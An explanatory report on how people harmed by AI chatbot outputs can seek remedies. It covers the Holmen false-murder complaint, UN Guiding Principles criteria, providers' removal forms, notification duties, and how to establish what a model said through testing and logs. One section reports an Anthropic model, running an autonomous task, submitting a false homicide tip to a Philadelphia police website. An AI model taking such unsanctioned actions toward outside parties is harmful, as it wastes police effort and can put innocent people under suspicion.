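# Remedies for people harmed by what an AI model says

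## What counts as a remedy when an output harms someone

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, perform many kinds of task in many different products. An output is anything such a model produces in response to a request, such as text or an image. Outputs sometimes harm people. A model may state falsely that a man has a criminal record, give a customer a wrong answer that costs her money, or rate a job applicant below equally good rivals because of a group she belongs to. A remedy puts such a wrong right. It can be a correction, an apology, compensation, an order to stop, or a change that prevents a repetition. Legislators, courts and companies designed most existing routes to a remedy for other sources of harm, such as newspaper articles, bank errors and social media posts.

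### Three people with a complaint

In March 2025 the privacy group Noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in support of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Lomas (2025), in *Norway*, reported that ChatGPT, when asked who Holmen was, had produced an answer saying that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill his third child, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison for the murders. None of this had happened. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which makes the rest more believable to anyone who knows him slightly.

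Holmen knew of the answer, apparently because he came across it in ChatGPT himself. If so, he also had a contract with OpenAI, because users accept its terms. Many other people harmed by an output will not know about it and will have no such contract. For example, a neighbour or prospective employer may type in someone's name, read the answer and tell nobody. The person named is then an affected third party, meaning someone harmed by an output they did not request.

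The other two examples are invented, but ordinary. A passenger asks the chatbot on an airline's website whether she can get her money back if she cancels. The chatbot says she can, so she buys the ticket, but the airline later refuses the refund because its rules do not allow one. The company that developed the model and makes it available is the provider. The airline, which uses the model in its own service, is the deployer, and the passenger is the user. (With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both provider and deployer.) The passenger knows what she read and what it cost her. She has a contract with the airline but usually none with the provider, whose name she may never have seen.

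Finally, an employer uses software built on a general-purpose model to rank job applications, and the software places a woman lower because she has a disability. In *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, listed the screening and ranking of applicants among the growing uses of AI in workplaces, and persons with disabilities among those at heightened risk. The applicant gets a rejection, if she gets any reply. The employer sees a ranked list of names, and the provider sees at most some requests among a great many. The harm may well go unnoticed, since it might show only when someone compares many rankings. She has no contract with the provider, and none yet with the employer.

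Who complains about a harm depends heavily on who knows of it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 disputes in which people made demands of those who build, use or govern AI systems. Individuals usually acted for themselves when the harm was tangible and clearly their own, such as a misleading answer from a chatbot. When the harm was diffuse or hard to trace to one victim, public-interest groups tended to take it up. The study selected well-documented, high-impact cases, so it leaves out job applicants who never learned why they were rejected.

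### How an output differs from a post

A social media post has an address, an author and an audience that the platform can count, and its words stay the same until someone edits them. Someone who objects to it can send the platform the link, and staff then read what the complainant read and leave the post up or take it down.

An output gives a complainant much less to act on. It appears in one conversation, which an outsider normally cannot see. The user wrote the question and the provider trained the model, but no human wrote the sentence about Holmen. It may have had one reader, or thousands who each saw a slightly different version, because the answer depends on the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and the version of the model, and the software commonly picks words partly at random. A complainant who repeats the question the next day may get a harmless answer.

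Something similar happened to Holmen. OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the story about the murders stopped appearing. Lomas reported that Noyb attributed the change to ChatGPT now looking up web pages about a person when answering. OpenAI pointed out that the complaint concerned an older version. Holmen and Noyb still feared that the model retained the false information. The answer's disappearance does not rule this out, because a product can stop displaying a statement even if nobody has removed what produced it. No authority had ruled on Holmen's complaint by then.

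The contrast with a post does not always hold. A user can publish a screenshot of an answer, which creates a post with an address. A model that works from retrieved pages may also repeat a falsehood that a person wrote, and then the page needs correcting too.

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

OpenAI displays the words "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." under its chat window. One view is that such a warning and the user's common sense deal with most of the problem. Users have every chance to learn that chatbots make mistakes. Only the user knows how she will use an answer, so she can best decide how carefully to check it. A provider whose model answers questions on every subject cannot verify each sentence beforehand. If it had to pay for every mistake, it would have good reason to make the model refuse to answer many useful questions.

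This is a fair argument between a provider and a user who could easily have looked the matter up. It is weaker against the passenger, because she asked the airline about its own rules, which is the obvious way to check them.

A disclaimer fails to protect an affected third party because someone else sees it. The warning appears to the neighbour who looks Holmen up, and Holmen cannot check an answer he doesn't know exists. Similarly, any warning about the ranking software appears on the employer's screen, not the applicant's. The most a disclaimer can do for either of them is make the person reading it more doubtful, and a neighbour who reads the false claim that Holmen killed his children may simply avoid him without looking further. Noyb also objected on legal grounds. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires personal data to be accurate, and Joakim Söderberg, a lawyer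 at Noyb, argued that a company cannot spread false information and then cancel its duty with a small disclaimer. That was one side's position in a pending complaint, and how much a disclaimer weighs in a defamation claim is a separate question for the courts.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011, are the most widely used general account of what a harmed person should be able to obtain from a company. Under them, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and people who are harmed should have access to an effective remedy. The principles are not a treaty, and nobody can sue under them.

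The United Nations text defines a grievance broadly, as a perceived injustice that touches someone's sense of entitlement, whether that sense is based on law, a contract, a promise or ordinary ideas of fairness. A grievance mechanism is any regular procedure through which people can raise a grievance and seek a remedy. A company's own procedure does not have to require that a complaint amount to a human rights abuse, so the passenger's complaint about her refund belongs there as much as Holmen's does.

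Remedies under the principles include apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, financial or other compensation, punishments such as fines, and measures to prevent future harm, such as injunctions and guarantees of non-repetition. The three complainants would want different remedies. A refund would remedy nearly all of the passenger's harm. The applicant could ask for a fresh assessment by a person, but if the employer has filled the post, compensation may be the only remedy left for her. Other disabled applicants will keep losing places until someone changes the software. Holmen needs the statement to stop. He might also want its readers to learn that it was false, but that is difficult because no one has told him who they are.

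B-Tech, a project of the UN human rights office (OHCHR), applies the principles to technology companies. According to its *Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021), the affected people are the best judges of whether a remedy is effective. A provider can easily consider a complaint about an output closed when the complainant does not. Lomas noted that in earlier complaints about false personal data, OpenAI had typically offered to block answers to the prompts in question but offered no way to correct them, which will satisfy some people but not others.

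#### Three routes

A complainant may go to court, to a state body that is not a court, such as a regulator, a human rights institution or an ombudsman (an independent office that investigates individual complaints, usually free of charge), or through a procedure outside the state, typically one that the company runs alone or with others. Under the principles, the state's courts and other bodies are the foundation, and company procedures add an early and quick stage. A company may not use its procedure to keep people from going to court, and it may not require them to try other routes before using that procedure.

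Each route has known weaknesses. Court costs can exceed what a claim is worth, and lawyers may see no reason to take it. Large numbers of people with small claims may also have no way to sue together, which would be a serious obstacle for a group of rejected applicants. A 2020 United Nations report on mechanisms outside the state, which include company procedures, concluded that few were fulfilling their intended role. The report covered business in general and predates today's public chatbots, but there is little reason to expect a young industry to have done better.

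The routes are meant to support one another, and OHCHR B-Tech describes courts, regulators, ombudsmen, companies and civil society groups as a single "remedy ecosystem". But in a companion paper on the needs of affected people, it reported that complainants struggle to find the right mechanism, partly because the business relationships behind a product make it hard to tell which company could help. The passenger would face this difficulty once the airline blamed its supplier.

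Principle 22 gives a loose rule for such cases. A company that caused or contributed to a harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. A company whose products are only linked to the harm through a business relationship has no such responsibility, although it may choose to help. The airline plainly contributed to the passenger's loss, but it is debatable whether the provider also contributed or was only linked to it. In a 2022 report on technology companies, the United Nations human rights office stated a broader expectation that a company should take part in remedial action when harm has occurred in connection with its products. The Working Group advises deployers to use their bargaining power to make providers cooperate, but a small firm buying access to a large provider's model will have little.

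#### The criteria of Principle 31

Principle 31 sets out eight criteria for judging any grievance mechanism other than a court. The UN Human Rights Council's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms* (2011) describes the five pilot projects that the criteria grew out of. The tests in the right-hand column show one way to apply the UN text to an AI provider and are not part of that text.

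| Criterion | Meaning | Test for an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people it serves trust it, and someone answers for its fairness | Can the team responsible for the model overrule the people who decide complaints? If so, it fails. |
| Accessible | People know of it and get help with barriers such as language or cost | Can someone without an account find it and complain in her own language? |
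| Predictable | Known steps, a time frame for each, and clear possible outcomes | Does the provider publish its deadlines and the remedies it can give? |
| Equitable | Complainants have fair access to information, advice and expertise | Will the provider share the records that she needs to prove her case? |
| Transparent | The parties hear of progress, and the public learns how the mechanism performs | Does the provider publish how many complaints it receives and upholds? |
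| Rights-compatible | Outcomes accord with international human rights | Does the fix end the harm without blocking true answers about her namesakes? |
| A source of continuous learning | Complaints lead to fewer future harms | Does one proven error prompt a search for others like it? |
| Based on engagement and dialogue (company procedures only) | The company consults likely users on the design and seeks agreed solutions | Did the provider consult people outside its customer base? |

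Nearly all of these criteria concern procedure. Only the requirement of compatibility with human rights directly concerns what the complainant receives, so a provider could do well on the others and still offer very little. Even a flawless procedure does not help an applicant who does not know that a model ranked her.

Under the last criterion, a company that is the subject of a complaint cannot legitimately decide it alone, according to the official commentary, which Shift's *Pillar 3* reproduces. The company should therefore look for a solution that both sides accept, and if someone has to rule, an independent third party should do it. This limit matters because, as Pi and colleagues found, institutions facing a challenge over AI commonly denied responsibility, played down the harm, defended the algorithm, restricted the means of complaint, avoided scrutiny, or made tactical concessions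 and delayed.

### What states and companies have done so far

Guidance has come faster than working procedures. OHCHR B-Tech's *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (2021) urged technology companies to set up procedures based on Principle 31, because a direct response from the company will often be the quickest route to a remedy. B-Tech has since also turned to prevention. Its guide to checking individual products for human rights risks was still in preparation in July 2026, according to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026).

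The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found some companies with procedures for complaints about AI, such as the consulting firm Accenture, where staff and others can raise concerns about the AI systems the firm deploys. More often, it found mechanisms short of money and enforcement powers, and people who could not complain because no one had told them that an AI system was involved. It recommended notifying people before a system is in use and again when it affects their rights, and shifting the burden of proof from the complainant to the company or public authority. However, the Working Group wrote mainly about systems built for one specific task and about organisations that buy AI without developing it.

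In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence from November 2023 to September 2025, with access to redress and remedy as one of 17 policy indicators. Where a country had a law, strategy or guideline in one of these areas, they found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases, and in 45% in developing economies. Those shares cover all the policy areas together and could be higher or lower for redress alone. Seventy countries had held training courses and workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body. The EU's AI Act accounted for 51 of the 76 cases in which protection had become enforceable since the first edition. Adams and colleagues made redress one of their ten priorities for the coming years. Their index covers only governments and has no data on how AI companies treat people who complain to them.

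## Taking in a complaint

Someone in Holmen's position can now complain to OpenAI without having an account. People can ask the company to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers because it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. Most of its large competitors have a similar process, though they differ in who may use it and what a complainant must send.

### OpenAI's removal request

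OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how to file a complaint. The complainant, or her legally authorized representative, opens the company's privacy portal and chooses the request to remove personal data from ChatGPT responses. She submits the details that appear in the responses, links to the chats, precise reasons for removing the information, a contact address and proof of identity, such as a government-issued document.

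The chat link is the hardest item for an affected third party to provide, because it normally has to come from the person who had the conversation. If a neighbour looked Holmen up, Holmen must either persuade the neighbour to share the chat or ask ChatGPT himself and hope for the same answer. The same problem arises with other chatbots. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted in its findings on xAI's chatbot Grok that outsiders can see a conversation in the Grok app only if the user shares its link, whereas anyone can see Grok's replies in public threads on X.

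OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers nine factors:

- the person's role in public life
- accuracy
- how relevant the information still is
- its sensitivity
- the public interest in it
- its effect on the person
- whether it comes from an official source
- whether it concerns crime or misconduct
- whether the person was a child at the time

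No factor decides the matter alone, and one weighty factor can outweigh several others. To judge accuracy, OpenAI relies on the evidence the complainant sends and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". A court decision or another authoritative source helps. If OpenAI refuses, the complainant can go to a data protection authority.

This suits people who can disprove a claim with a document. Holmen could presumably obtain a certificate showing that he has no criminal record. If ChatGPT generates a false claim that a manager bullied her staff, she has no similar document to send, because no official register would show that she didn't.

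According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), once OpenAI receives the form, it verifies that the information relates to the requester, then checks whether the model produces it, and only then assesses the request. If it cannot link the information to the requester, for example because the name is common, it neither corrects nor blocks anything. This protects namesakes but leaves people with common names without a remedy. OpenAI gave the Canadian regulators no figures on how often it can make this link. It may also refuse to delete information about public figures, whom it identifies mostly by whether they have a Wikipedia page. The regulators did not get enough evidence to judge that test.

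The regulators concluded that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models they examined, produced about them. The federal commissioner accepted that later measures had largely fixed this, mainly because OpenAI changed what it does after accepting a request. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, OpenAI also promised to explain better how users can challenge the data it sends them when they ask for a copy. This change is due within six months of the May 2026 report and does little for people who have never used ChatGPT.

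### What other providers accept

Google's *Report Content for Legal Reasons* describes a general form for content on any of its products, and Google has a separate form for people whose likeness someone has put into an AI image or video. The software vendor Workalizer says that Gemini, Google's chatbot, also has an option under each answer to report a legal issue. Anthropic, which makes Claude, invites people to write if they are concerned about their personal data in Claude's answers. xAI (2025) takes correction requests from people in Europe. Saltman's *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data* reports that Meta has a form whose only option is a concern about personal information in an AI response. Microsoft points users of its Copilot chatbot to a flag below each answer and a feedback button, and describes no form for anyone else. Microsoft's *How to report a concern or contact Bing*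 explains how to report search results but warns that the company removes them only in narrow circumstances.

| Channel | Open to people without an account? | What the complainant supplies | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, removal request | Yes | Chat links, reasons, proof of identity | Personal data in ChatGPT's answers |
| Google, legal form | The instructions mention no account | Exact web address, reasons | Content that breaks the law or violates someone's rights |
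| Google, likeness form | No | Name, country, the image or video, a selfie check | Images and videos made with Google's AI; adults only |
| Anthropic | Yes | Name, email address, the prompt, a screenshot or details of the answer | Consumer versions of Claude |
| Meta | Yes, in an earlier version of the form | Name, email address and country, in that version | Personal information in an AI response |
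| Microsoft, Copilot | Only if they can see the answer on screen | A flag or a comment | Any answer that causes concern |
| xAI | Yes | The request, and proof of identity if xAI wants it | Europe only |

Anthropic's requirements are the easiest for an affected third party to meet, because a neighbour can more easily send Holmen a screenshot than a link. Google's legal form suits web pages better than chats because it requires the address of the content.

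The likeness form is narrower than its title suggests. Google first checks automatically whether its own AI made the image, and rejects the complaint if it didn't. If Google upholds a complaint, it may block or restrict the account of the user who made the image, but a complainant who wants the image taken down has to use the legal form. A sixteen-year-old whose classmates faked a picture of her cannot use the likeness form.

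Meta's form seems to offer fewer options than it once did. Tom's Guide's *How to stop Facebook from training its AI on your data* described an earlier version that also let people ask to access, correct or delete third-party information that Meta used for training. Saltman found only the option about AI responses, nine steps into Facebook's menus. He was writing for Redact, which offers software for deleting posts and benefits if Meta's procedure looks poor, but the number of options on a form is easy to check.

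The companies that run these channels promise little about the result. xAI says it will make reasonable efforts to correct a false statement about a person but warns that this may not be feasible. Anthropic's privacy policy contains almost the same sentence, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms.

None of the privacy forms suits the passenger who lost the price of her ticket or the applicant whom the software ranked too low. The passenger can flag an answer if she has it on screen, but the applicant never saw one. Anthropic's procedure also excludes its business products, the kind an airline or employer would buy. Both women have to start with the deployer, which largely decides for itself whether to have a procedure for errors by its chatbot or ranking software.

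### OpenAI's figures for 2024

OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) gives worldwide figures for 2024. The company received 76,626 correction requests, completed 75,560 in whole or in part and denied 1,066. It also received 751,976 deletion requests and 1,633,986 requests for access to data. On average, it responded to each type of request in less than 72 hours.

Nearly 99% of those who asked OpenAI for a correction got at least part of what they wanted, but OpenAI does not separate requests about account details from requests about outputs. A user who fixes a misspelled name in her profile may count the same as a man who wants ChatGPT to stop calling him a murderer.

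Most of the requests are probably about accounts. OpenAI describes them as coming from users, includes those made directly in ChatGPT, and gives failure to verify the account as an example of why it denies them. It also told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the vast majority of access requests concern accounts. A response within three days is unremarkable if software changes a profile, but would be very fast if staff had to weigh nine factors and check a passport. The figures therefore don't show how often people harmed by an output succeed. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how many requests concerned outputs and how many of those led it to change something.

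### Choices for whoever designs the intake

Without identity checks, a man could pose as his former business partner and have her achievements removed from ChatGPT's answers. But the checks require a complainant to give a copy of her passport to the company she accuses of mishandling her data, and some people have no suitable document. The GDPR allows a company to ask for more information when it has reasonable doubts about who is writing. xAI's practice of asking where necessary fits this rule better than demanding proof from everyone.

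The identity check could instead depend on what the complainant asks for. If someone reports that a model calls a living man a murderer, the provider can investigate no matter who sent the report. Identity matters more when someone asks the provider to suppress information that may be true.

A provider with thousands of complaints also has to decide which to handle first. Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles advises companies to begin with the most severe harms and those that could not be put right after a delay. The most severe complaints may not be the most urgent. A false statement that someone was convicted of murder is severe whenever it appears. A false statement that a nurse has no licence is milder, but correcting it is of little use to her after the hospital has hired someone else. A complaint form could therefore ask whether anyone is about to act on what the model said. Some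 complainants would exaggerate, so staff would have to check a sample of these claims.

Google promises only to try to respond to valid notices as soon as it can. The GDPR gives companies one month, which they can extend by two more for complex or numerous requests. During that time, the model may repeat the statement to anyone who asks the same question. But a two-day limit would tempt providers to accept or reject every complaint without investigating. A provider could block a serious accusation provisionally within days and take the month to decide on the complaint.

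Acknowledging a complaint takes almost no effort. Google sends an email and a reference number for legal reports, so the complainant can later prove when the company knew. For likeness complaints, it confirms receipt but gives no updates on the investigation, which does not meet the Principle 31 requirement to keep the parties informed of progress.

#### People who want true facts removed

A doctor with a disciplinary record may not want chatbots to mention it. If he complains, the provider hears only his side, because an output has no author to defend it, and agreeing with him is usually easier than arguing.

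OpenAI's factors give some protection, since the company is more inclined to keep information about someone's professional conduct. But a company that cannot investigate may believe a forged letter and turn away an honest complainant who has no documents. Penalties for false complaints may deter some people, and Google's *Legal Help Center* has a misuse policy in its pages on legal removals.

The provider would do better to ask whether anything supports the statement. If it finds a court record or news report behind an accusation, the complainant should have to answer it. If a reasonable search finds nothing, the provider should treat the accusation as invented. The complainant would not have to disprove it, and the provider would not have to establish what really happened. This would also follow the UN Working Group's advice to shift the burden of proof to the company. Some true but unpublished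 accusations would disappear from answers, which is acceptable because a chatbot is a poor place to make an accusation without a source.

### Laws that require a complaint channel

China's rule is the broadest of those considered here and is not limited to personal data or to any one kind of harm. Article 15 of its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires providers of services to the public to set up a convenient way to complain, publish their procedure and response times, handle complaints promptly and report the outcome.

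The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers complaints about personal data. A company must make it easy to complain, for instance by providing an electronic form. It must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, respond without undue delay and tell the complainant the result. Its response must include enquiries into the subject of the complaint, as far as appropriate. A provider that only reads what the complainant sends may struggle to meet this requirement when the facts are disputed.

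The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online services handle illegal content. Article 16 requires hosting services to accept electronic notices from any person or organisation. A notice tells a company that a particular piece of content is false, unlawful or harmful, but a DSA notice must claim that it is illegal. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* offers a form under Article 16 but addresses it to users. How far the article covers a chatbot's answers is debatable, because the DSA defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, and the model produces the answers. OpenAI's contact point for European users consists of an AI chat and a North American telephone number. The company asks people to write in English and replies in English even if they don't.

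The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, also includes a complaint point, but only for copyright holders who believe a provider has broken the code's copyright commitments. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The passenger and the applicant therefore get little from the European rules. A wrong answer about refunds is not a data protection matter, and it is unlikely to count as illegal content. The applicant can use data protection law against the employer, but only if she suspects that software ranked her.

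### People who never learn of the harm

Every procedure so far depends on someone complaining. Nobody outside Anthropic was in a position to object when its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, 2026. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the company's account. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One was the police site, where the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a murder.

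CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the event. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam; nobody had forwarded it to them. Landymore stressed the months of silence in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). Anthropic published a report on October 9 and said it had notified every agency involved in this and similar incidents.

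The practical damage was probably small, but only by luck. If an investigator had followed up the tip, it could have wasted police time or, if it had named someone, put an innocent person under suspicion. No outside user could have reported the problem, because Anthropic was running the model itself.

A duty to inform people is weak unless the company must also look for incidents, because it can only tell people about what it has found. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pressed Anthropic on both points in a letter about earlier security incidents, asking whether the company had told those affected and whether the three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones.

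#### When a company should inform them

Existing notification duties mostly don't require companies to tell people that a model has made a harmful claim about them. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about a data breach that puts them at high risk, but a breach is a failure of security, such as a leak, and a model's false claim that someone committed a crime is not. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the authorities, but the Act doesn't require them to tell the victims. The Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, to tell people when such a system is used to help make decisions about them. That would at least give a job applicant a reason to ask questions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply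 from August 2026.

A company that knows of a specific harm to an identifiable person should tell that person if they could do something about it. The Philadelphia police clearly met this test, because they could check whether anyone had acted on the tip. The victim's relatives are a harder case, because once the police had confirmed that nobody had read the tip, telling the family might have caused more distress than the tip had.

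For ordinary conversations, the duty has to be narrower. To find every false statement about a person, a provider would have to search users' private chats and work out which person with that name each answer was about. Telling Holmen that someone had asked about him might also reveal who asked. A provider that upholds a complaint can reasonably check whether the same falsehood appears in answers to similar questions, but it often can't find the people who have already read it.

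Deployers can usually reach the people affected much more easily. An airline that discovers its chatbot has been misstating the refund rules may have a record of the chats and contact details for the customers who then bought tickets. An employer that finds a fault in its ranking software has the address of every applicant. Neither needs to wait for a complaint before writing to those customers or applicants.

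## Establishing what the model said and who saw it

A complaint about an output usually starts with a screenshot or someone's memory of an answer. The company then has to find out whether its model produced that answer, how often it does so, and who else has read it. A complainant who wants the model to stop making a false statement only has to show that the model makes it, but one who wants compensation for a damaged reputation must also show that somebody else read it.

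### Why the same question gets different answers

A model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at a temperature of zero, the software should in theory always pick the most likely token.

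In practice the answers still vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports tests in which gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given the same prompts repeatedly at temperature zero. The number of distinct answers was about 24% of the number of runs. It rose to 57% when the prompts changed slightly, and at a temperature of 0.7 almost every run gave a new answer. The answers at temperature zero shared most of their words, so a false accusation may come and go less often than these figures suggest. How often it does depends largely on how probable the model makes its words. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), small numerical differences between runs hardly matter for a token with a probability near 0 or 1, but matter a good deal between 0.2 and 0.8.

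Users often cannot turn off the randomness in a model's answers. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let them set the temperature. When GPT-5 did the same task three times in that study, the number of valid results changed between runs for 10 of 43 items, but the overall success rate stayed close to 96%. Single answers can vary while the overall rate stays fairly steady, so it makes sense to ask how often a model makes a false claim.

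Memory and retrieval can alter an answer, as can chance and unannounced changes of model. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may repeat an accusation to a woman because she mentioned it last week. If the model works from retrieved pages, its answer can change when someone edits a page or the search engine ranks another one higher.

### What a usable record contains

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises researchers to record the model version, settings and date, and to archive the raw outputs. A complainant needs much the same information, but other people hold most of it.

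| Part of the record | Why it matters | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and the earlier conversation | Shows whether the user suggested the claim | The user; the provider or deployer, until deletion |
| The full answer, with any warnings | Shows what a reader would have understood | The same |
| Date and time | Ties the answer to a version of the model | The same |
| Product, model version and settings | Allows a fair repetition | The user knows the product; the provider knows the exact version; a deployer knows what instructions it added |
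| Sources shown and pages retrieved | Shows whether a person wrote the falsehood first | The user sees the links; the company may keep the text |
| Other people who received the claim | Shows how far it spread | The provider or deployer; the readers themselves |

The conversation around a false statement can decide a case. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could not open the document he asked about, and the journalist found out within about ninety minutes that the accusation was untrue. Both facts counted against Walters. A screenshot of only the accusation would have left out the warning.

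Screenshots are easy to fake. A link to the chat is better evidence because the provider can compare it with its own copy, but the user can delete the chat. Anyone who sees a harmful answer should therefore save both a screenshot and the link.

### How many attempts are enough

Without a saved answer, the complainant has to ask the model again. Suppose it makes the false claim in 2% of its answers to a question. A complainant who asks 50 times has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never seeing the claim, and might then conclude that they had been mistaken. They would need to ask 149 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

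The same calculation applies when a provider tests a repair. If 50 attempts show no error, the provider has learned little, because this would happen 36% of the time even if the repair had done nothing. When *n* attempts show no error, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. (The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate *p*.) After 300 attempts without an error, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. A rate just under 1% can still be too high, since if 10,000 people ask the question, nearly 100 of them would read the false claim.

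These figures assume that the attempts are independent, so each attempt should start in a new chat with memory switched off. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers can influence its later ones. In the tests of gpt-4o-mini, feeding previous answers back in reduced the variety of new ones.

The attempts must also resemble what real users ask. Asking "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" 300 times doesn't show how the model answers someone who misspells his name or asks in Norwegian. A provider can spread its 300 attempts over many wordings, but then it tests each one only a few times. If only ten attempts use the misspelled name and none produces an error, the error rate for that spelling could still be about a quarter. Testing through the developer interface can also be misleading, because the consumer product may add instructions, memory or web search.

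### Answers provoked on purpose

A user who wants a scandalous answer can usually steer a model towards one, so companies often object that the complainant provoked the output. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, whose image generator sometimes reproduced Getty's watermark, and tested the generator with prompts that included Getty's own captions. Stability called this "wilful contrivance", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) reports that both sides' experts eventually agreed that the tests probably overstated how often watermarks appeared. The court still found some limited, historic trade mark infringement. Getty's tests could show that the generator was able to produce watermarks, but they were a poor guide to how often ordinary users saw them.

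Estimating a rate also requires counting the prompts that failed. Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics handed over the nearly 5,000 prompts and answers they relied on, but not their other attempts. Anthropic argued that these successes might have taken hundreds of failures. In May 2025 the court refused Anthropic's demand for all the other prompts as too broad (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025). It later accepted a narrower argument, quoted in the *Joint Discovery Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), that if the publishers present evidence that Anthropic's safeguards failed, fairness requires letting Anthropic show how often they worked. The publishers then had to disclose how many of a set of 15,000 prompts had produced lyrics and how many had not (Chat GPT Is Eating the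 World, *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic*, 2025).

A complaint procedure can collect the same information at much lower cost by asking complainants how many attempts they made. A complainant who reports three false answers in 150 attempts gives the provider a rough rate of 2%. If she reports only the three false answers, nobody can tell whether she made 4 attempts or 4,000.

Companies tend to be too quick to dismiss false claims that a model makes in reply to leading questions. If the prompt was "Write a story in which my neighbour is a murderer", the result is fiction and isn't evidence of a false claim. But a neighbour who has heard a rumour may well type "What was Holmen convicted of?" If the model answers with an invented court, date and sentence, it has added a great deal to what the question assumed. The provider should ask whether someone who wanted to know the truth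 might plausibly have typed the prompt.

### Searching the logs for readers

Tests show what a model tends to produce now, but finding out who read a particular claim in the past requires logs. A copyright dispute has revealed the most about these logs. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and want to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025, OpenAI told the court that it could not search a large set of logs for specific content and would have to build a tool to do so. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI had been able to run such searches all along. According to the motion, OpenAI has a collection of 78 million de-identified conversations and searchable tables of the last 30 days of logs, which it later deletes or compresses. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that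 OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

If a provider can search its recent logs at all, looking for a rare name should be much easier than looking for passages from millions of articles, although the provider would still have to rule out other people with the same name.

Older chats may no longer exist. Lightcap (2025) explains in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that OpenAI normally removes chats within 30 days after a user deletes them. It also removes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and it never logs them for customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. If an employer ranks job applicants with software covered by such an agreement, OpenAI keeps no copy, so the employer's own records may be the only ones.

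A court can suspend the deletion of chat logs. In the copyright case, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs, even those that users had asked it to delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Wang, 2025). The duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025 (*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI kept most of what it had already saved but, with few exceptions, did not keep chats from Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, which includes Norway, where Holmen's neighbours live.

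#### Samples and privacy

Courts have dealt with the volume of logs by using samples. In the lyrics case, the parties assumed that 0.006% of Claude's answers contained lyrics. The publishers wanted 24.5 million records, enough to estimate that share to within 5% of its value, according to the *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025). Anthropic proposed one million. The court settled on five million, which should contain about 300 answers with lyrics, give or take 34. Van Keulen's earlier order, *Judge Van Keulen discovery order Mar 25 2025* (2025), had required that each answer stay with its prompt and barred Anthropic from later calling the sample unrepresentative.

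Sampling chat logs suits publishers with huge catalogues but is nearly useless to one person. OpenAI has to hand over 20 million conversations out of tens of billions, which is fewer than one in 500. If 100 people had asked ChatGPT about Holmen, the sample would most likely contain none of those chats.

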